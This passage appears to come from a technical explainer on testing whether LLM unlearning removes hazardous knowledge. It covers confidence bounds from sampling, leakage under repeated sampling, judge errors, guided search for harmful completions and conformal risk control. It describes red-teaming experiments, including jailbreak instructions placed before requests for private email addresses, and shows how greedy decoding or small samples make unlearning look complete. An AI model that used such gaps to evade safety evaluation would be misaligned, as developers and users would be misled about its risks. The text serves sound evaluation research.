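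KL(P‖Q) also grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the curve held there, forgetting would keep increasing as harmful output approached zero, even if the model's other responses had stopped changing. That seems unlikely, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from a fit to ordinary fine-tuning. The fit also doesn't give an upper bound on the damage at a given divergence.

### Benign questions that the averages miss

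Six benchmarks test a tiny part of what a language model can do. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model cannot. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. To find questions further from the removed topic, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions, rewarding it more when the unlearned model answered worse. They filtered out invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set.

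The experiments tested NPO and two variants of gradient ascent on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and RMU on Zephyr-7B with biology papers. LLMU combines gradient ascent with random answers and training on retained data. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the table, a score of 1, usually given to an incomplete or meaningless answer, counts as a failure.

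| Method | Failures near the topic | Failures found by search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with retained data | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The original models failed on none of the nearby questions and on at most 1% of the others. The nearby questions give a reasonable idea of the damage around the topic because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers. The search for distant questions kept only those that had already produced the worst possible answers, so a high figure like RMU's 98.7% was almost inevitable. It shows that such questions exist and are not hard to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

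Some of the questions found by search were not very distant either. For RMU, the questions found this way were about as varied in meaning as the nearby ones, and Ko and colleagues suggest that the search stayed close to biology. One was about how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry, and a developer would want the model to answer it.

Of the four methods, gradient ascent with a KL penalty did the most damage near the unlearned topic, although it was the only one that explicitly penalised divergence from the original model's outputs on retained data. The retained data were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and accuracy on them rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. The penalty seems to have protected the kind of question it covered, but a small average divergence on TruthfulQA would have given no assurance about answers to harmless chemistry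 questions.

To repair the damage, the researchers fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions it had failed, once with ordinary log-loss and once by minimising KL divergence, presumably from the original model's answers. This brought back some of the harm. Before the repair, a classifier had flagged none of the model's responses to the 50 harmful prompts. The share of flagged responses approximates the average probability of harmful output, but with so few prompts, a true rate of several percent could still produce a result of zero.

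| Repair | Failures near the topic | Responses flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary log-loss | 0% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 0% | 90% |

The repair used only benign questions, and separate limits for benign and hazardous prompts would have allowed it to succeed without any harm returning. Harm returned anyway, which is evidence that the model's shared parameters closely tie the two kinds of answer together, at least under this method. A different repair might do better, since one using log-loss restored the nearby answers just as fully and brought back much less harm.

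The researchers also ran three rounds in which they added the failed questions to the retained data and unlearned again from the original model, stopping each time when the classifier flagged no harmful responses. Failures near the topic fell to 8.1% after the first round, rose to 65.2% after the second, and fell to 27.6% after the third, even though suppression looked equally complete each time.

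## Testing for suppression and preservation

Ko and colleagues found no harmful output in 50 responses, which is weak evidence of suppression. A model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time would pass the same test about once in 13 attempts. The number of responses needed grows quickly as the target rate of harmful responses falls.

### How many clean responses are enough

Suppose a developer samples n independent responses to one prompt and finds no harmful ones. If the true probability of harmful output is ε, this happens with probability (1 − ε)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of ε that makes this probability 5%:

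ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show that ε is at most 0.0001 for one prompt, the developer needs 29,956 clean responses in a row. If ε were higher, a test of that size would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

| Clean responses | Upper bound on ε | Chance of harmful output in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost certain |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
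| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

The last column shows why the target has to reflect how people will use the model. At a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 attempts produce at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%. Keeping that probability at 1% requires a rate of about one in a million, which takes three million clean responses to show. In general, to show a 99% chance that an attacker gets no harmful response, the developer has to sample about 300 times as many responses as the attacker.

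A single harmful response among 30,000 raises the upper bound to 0.016%. A developer who wants to allow for one and still keep the bound at 0.01% needs about 47,400 responses. The developer has to choose the sample size before testing, because retesting until a test finds no harmful responses invalidates the bound. If 14 versions of a model all have a harmful response rate of exactly 0.01%, each has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-response test, and the chance that at least one passes is 51%.

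### Sampling instead of taking one answer

Many unlearning papers test a model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per prompt. If a model starts its answer with a refusal 51% of the time and with the fact it was meant to forget 49% of the time, greedy decoding shows only the refusal.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing the distribution of responses instead. Their binary bound is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, a standard confidence limit for a proportion, which reduces to the formula above when no response leaks anything. They applied it to a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten them, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper bound exceeded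 10% for 38% of the questions. The correct answers are the evidence of leakage, because a high upper bound can also result from a small sample. Even 28 responses with no leaks give a bound above 10%.

They also give a bound for graded scores, such as the share of words a response has in common with the true answer. With confidence 1 − α, the probability that a response scores above any chosen level is at most the observed fraction of responses above that level plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). For 1,024 responses and 95% confidence, this bound is 3.8% even if no response scored above the level, compared with 0.29% for the binary bound. Showing that the rate is at most 0.0001 with the graded bound would take about 150 million responses. For rare harm, it is much better to define harmful responses in advance and count them.

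Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what a user can get from several attempts. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. If each response either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability of at least one leak. When c of n sampled responses leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For example, if two of 200 responses leak, the estimated chance of a leak in 64 attempts is 54%. Taking all 200 into account gives a steadier estimate than drawing just 64 and checking for a leak.

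On three benchmarks, including WMDP, leakage rose sharply with the number of sampled answers, k, for almost every method tested. One question was about a news article reporting that Polish bus route 666 would be renumbered 669, and asked for the new number. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding, but each produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. A model retrained without the article did too, which suggests that some of the measured leakage is lucky guessing. Comparing an unlearned model's rate of correct answers with a retrained model's would help to separate guessing from retained knowledge.

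Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method that repeatedly samples the model and adds its most revealing responses to the forget set. On TOFU, it brought leakage close to zero even with 128 attempts per question. But 128 clean responses to one question are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate of up to 2.3% on that question. They also fit a power law to the growth in leakage with the number of attempts, which is risky to extend beyond the numbers tested. If a question has a fixed leak rate, the chance of avoiding a leak falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is eventually much faster than a power law.

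### Errors by the judge

All these counts rely on a human or automated judge. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses, it flags at least a share sε of all responses. When it flags none of n responses, we can therefore conclude only that ε is at most about 3/(sn).

The developer must also estimate s. If the judge catches 90 of 100 known harmful responses, s is at least 84% with 95% confidence, and the developer needs about 36,000 responses instead of 30,000. This estimate holds only if the known examples resemble the harmful responses the updated model would give. A judge that catches 90% of plain English instructions might miss all instructions written as computer code, and correcting for the average detection rate would not reveal that failure.

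False alarms can make a safe model appear to miss the target. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a safe model gets about 30 flags in 30,000 responses. Counting every flag as a harmful response gives an upper bound of 0.14%, 14 times the target. People can review the 30 flagged responses, but they can't easily review the other 29,970 for harmful ones that the judge missed.

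### One prompt, sampled prompts and all prompts

A developer who can sample 30,000 responses could draw them all from one prompt, but this bounds the rate only on that prompt. They could instead draw 30,000 prompts at random from some distribution and sample one response to each. If all the responses are clean, the average rate over that distribution is at most 0.0001, though the rate on individual prompts may be much higher.

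Separate bounds for many prompts require many responses. To show with 95% joint confidence that each of 100 prompts has a rate of at most 0.0001, the developer needs about 76,000 clean responses per prompt, or 7.6 million in total. These bounds don't cover prompts outside the 100 tested.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) addresses the middle case with a programming language for defining distributions of prompts. A program might link related harmful questions in a graph, then follow a random path through it to create a conversation. *Lumos* draws such prompts independently, has a judge score the model's responses, and computes confidence limits for the average rate of acceptable behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues say that the results depend on the judge's accuracy, but they treat improving judges as a separate problem and don't correct for the judge's errors.

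Another *Lumos* experiment avoids sampling responses. For each prompt, a verifier called Beaver computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model will reveal private data, and *Lumos* combines these bounds across prompts. The researchers put randomly assembled jailbreak instructions before requests for email addresses, and tested Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 on 50 prompts from each of ten distributions. Averaged over the distributions, the probability of revealing private data was between 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 and between 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2.

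When the researchers instead sampled one response per prompt, the limits were only 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the gap to the models' default decoding settings, which produce samples that don't represent all the text a model could generate. A safety claim should state the sampling settings, because changing them changes Q.

A developer who uses the verifier still needs many prompts. *Lumos* uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to combine the verifier's results, and the error margin shrinks as results vary less between prompts. Even if the verifier proved that the probability of harmful output was zero on every sampled prompt, the developer would need about 86,000 prompts to show with 95% confidence that the average probability is at most 0.0001.

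Unlike VALID's bound, no test on sampled prompts covers every prompt.

### Proving that some harm remains

An upper bound on the probability of harmful output shows how common it could still be, and a lower bound above zero proves that some remains. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero until a harmful response appears, which may take millions of attempts.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses instead. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token, so the probability of a path is the probability that a response begins with those tokens. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Adding up the probabilities of separate harmful beginnings then gives a lower bound on ε, because the search may miss some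 but counts none twice.

The search has to find the right branches among an enormous number, and it works as follows.

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model, and average the tested model's internal activations on each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harm.
2. Score each partial response by its probability and by how closely its activations match that direction.
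3. Extend the partial response with the highest score by each of its most probable next tokens.
4. When the judge finds a partial response harmful, add its probability to the lower bound and stop extending it.
5. Spend the second half of the computing budget completing the most promising unfinished responses.

If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm and the lower bound is weaker, but still valid. Unlike a bound from sampling, this bound has no 5% chance of error.

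One test asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of a harmful response. About 69 responses, all harmless, would give this bound under the two-sided limits that Nazeri and colleagues use, which are slightly looser than the formula above. The guided search raised the lower bound from zero to 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves the upper bound about 120,000 times higher than the lower bound.

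A positive lower bound disproves a claim of complete removal, but it may be too small to matter. For the model Phi-4, a similar question gave a lower bound of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true rate, a service that answered the question a billion times a day would give a harmful response less than once a century on average. The search is still useful to developers, who can use the harmful responses it finds for further training.

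The bound also depends on the judge's accuracy. In the explosives tests, the judge checked only for certain ingredient names, and it counted one response as harmful even though the response listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient. False positives like this make a lower bound too high, and false negatives make an upper bound too low.

### Conformal risk control

The bounds so far describe a finished system. Conformal risk control uses test data to choose a setting that keeps the system's average failure rate below a target. For example, if a service gives each draft response a suspicion score and withholds drafts that score at or above a threshold, the developer can use calibration prompts to set that threshold.

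1. Draw 9,999 hazardous prompts and generate one draft for each.
2. Have a judge decide which drafts are harmful.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest suspicion score of any harmful draft.

A new harmful draft is released only if its score is lower than every harmful calibration draft's. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the 9,999 calibration prompts, meaning that shuffling all 10,000 wouldn't change their joint distribution, it is no more likely than any of the others to have produced the lowest score. The probability of releasing a harmful response is therefore at most 1/10,000. More generally, a developer who could tolerate a rate of α would choose the loosest threshold at which the number of harmful calibration drafts released, plus one, is at most α times 10,000.

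This needs only a third as many prompts as the clean-sample test because its guarantee is weaker. The 1/10,000 is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new prompts, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a system that fails more often. Alkhatib and colleagues recommend a related method, learn-then-test, which keeps a candidate threshold only if the data show, with a chosen confidence, that its failure rate is low enough. For a rate of 1/10,000 at 95% confidence, this again takes about 30,000 prompts if no harmful responses are released, and more if the developer tests several thresholds. Alkhatib and colleagues also require useful answers to retained questions, which takes separate calibration data.

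Both methods assume that prompts in use resemble the calibration prompts. If every kind of prompt is at most 100 times as common in use as in calibration, the bound on harmful output loosens by at most a factor of 100, from 0.01% to 1%. No such factor exists for a jailbreak that never appears in calibration, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

| Method | Bound on harmful output | Scope | Judge error that invalidates it |
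|---|---|---|---|
| Binary bound of Scholten and colleagues | Upper, with chosen confidence | One prompt | Missing harmful responses |
| *Lumos* | Lower and upper, with chosen confidence | Average over a defined prompt distribution | Misses for the upper bound, false alarms for the lower |
| Guided search of Nazeri and colleagues | Lower, certain | One prompt | False alarms |
| Conformal risk control | Upper, on average over calibration sets | Prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts | Missing harmful responses |

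### Estimating KL(P‖Q)

Testing preservation doesn't require a judge. To estimate KL(P‖Q), the developer samples responses from the original model on benign prompts and computes the log-probability of each response under both models. The estimate is the average of

ln P(y|x) − ln Q(y|x).

The average log-ratio over sampled responses is a correct estimate of the KL divergence on average, but individual estimates can be far off. For small changes, the standard deviation of the log-ratio is about √(2 × KL). If the true divergence is 0.01 nats per response, the standard deviation is about 0.14, so 100 responses give a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the divergence itself. About a quarter of such estimates would be negative, although KL divergence cannot be. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 20,000 responses.

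Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, improve the estimate by using the probabilities that both models assign to every possible next token. At each position in a sampled response, the developer uses these probabilities to calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. By the chain rule, adding these values over each response and averaging across responses gives an estimate that is also correct on average. This estimate is never negative, its variance is never larger than that of the simple estimate, and it takes little extra computation.

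They tested this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They sampled from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment measured KL(Q‖P). With one response for each of 512 prompts, the estimates had a mean of 6.76 nats, and their standard deviation fell from 0.16 with the simple method to 0.11. The simple method would need about twice as many responses to reach the same precision.

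### Rare large ratios

Suppose the original model gives a correct but unusual answer once in 1,000 responses, and the update makes it e^20 times less likely. This adds 0.02 nats to KL(P‖Q). A sample of 100 responses misses the answer 90% of the time and so underestimates the divergence. If the sample includes the answer once, it puts this contribution at 0.2 nats, which is ten times too high. Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal the error if every sample misses the answer. The token-level method helps if the update suppresses the answer at a point that other sampled responses also reach, because it counts every possible next token there. It can still miss changes that occur only after a rare beginning.

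A popular alternative estimate is more vulnerable to rare responses. For KL(P‖Q), it adds Q(y|x)/P(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. Under mild conditions the added term averages zero, and the sum is never negative. But if the update made a rare response 1,000 times as likely, sampling it once adds nearly 1,000 to the total. In the film-review experiment, this method's estimates averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to negative reviews that were much more likely before fine-tuning, and the bias to numerical instability.

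Sampling cannot certify a maximum divergence, because the largest probability ratio may occur on a response too rare to appear in the sample. If the update deletes a response that the original model gives once in a billion samples, D∞(P‖Q) is infinite, but 30,000 samples would almost certainly not include that response.

Sampling can certify a limit with slack instead. If k is the largest log-ratio among n responses from P, then with 95% confidence the slack is at most about 3/n, so for every set of responses S on that prompt,

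Q(S) ≥ e^(−k) · (P(S) − 3/n).

To limit increases in a response's probability, the developer has to sample from the updated model, Q, and use the largest value of ln(Q/P), because samples from the original model, P, rarely include responses that are common only in Q. If the developer samples one response for each of n random prompts, both limits apply to averages over the prompts.

### A worked report

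In a hypothetical example, a developer has unlearned nerve-agent synthesis from a chat model. They tested the judge on 100 known harmful responses, and it caught 90. They also had people review every response it flagged. All samples and log-ratios use the settings of the deployed service.

| Claim | Prompts | Reference | Direction | Unit | Sample and result | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
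| Harmful output is at most 0.01% on one question | One fixed question about synthesis | None | Upper bound | Response | 36,000 from Q, none harmful | Safety with other wordings, a prefilled answer or further fine-tuning |
| Harmful output averages at most 0.01% | 36,000 drawn at random from a defined hazardous distribution | None | Upper bound | Response | One from Q per prompt, none harmful | That no single prompt always works, or that attackers' prompts are similar |
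| Some harmful output remains | The same fixed question | None | Lower bound | Response | Guided search found a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ | How much higher the true rate is |
| The original's usual answers remain likely | 20,000 random benign prompts | P | KL(P‖Q) | Nats per response | One from P per prompt, 0.010 ± 0.002 | That no answer was lost on a few prompts |
| Large increases are rare | 30,000 random benign prompts | P | ln(Q/P), sampled from Q | Response | One from Q per prompt, none more than 4.5 times as likely | What happens in the remaining 0.01% of responses |

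According to the first and third rows, the probability of a harmful output on the fixed question is between 0.00003% and 0.01%. At the upper limit, 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output, so this evidence would be more adequate for a service that blocks users after a few suspicious requests than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The fourth row limits only the average damage. Its ± 0.002 margin is estimated from the sample, so it doesn't account for rare large ratios that the sample missed.

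Five of the developer's figures have 95% confidence: the judge's accuracy and every row except the third. Together, these guarantee only that the chance of all five being right is at least about 75%. Using 99% confidence for each would raise this to about 95%, but the upper bounds would require about 54% more clean responses, and more still once the lower estimate of the judge's accuracy is taken into account.
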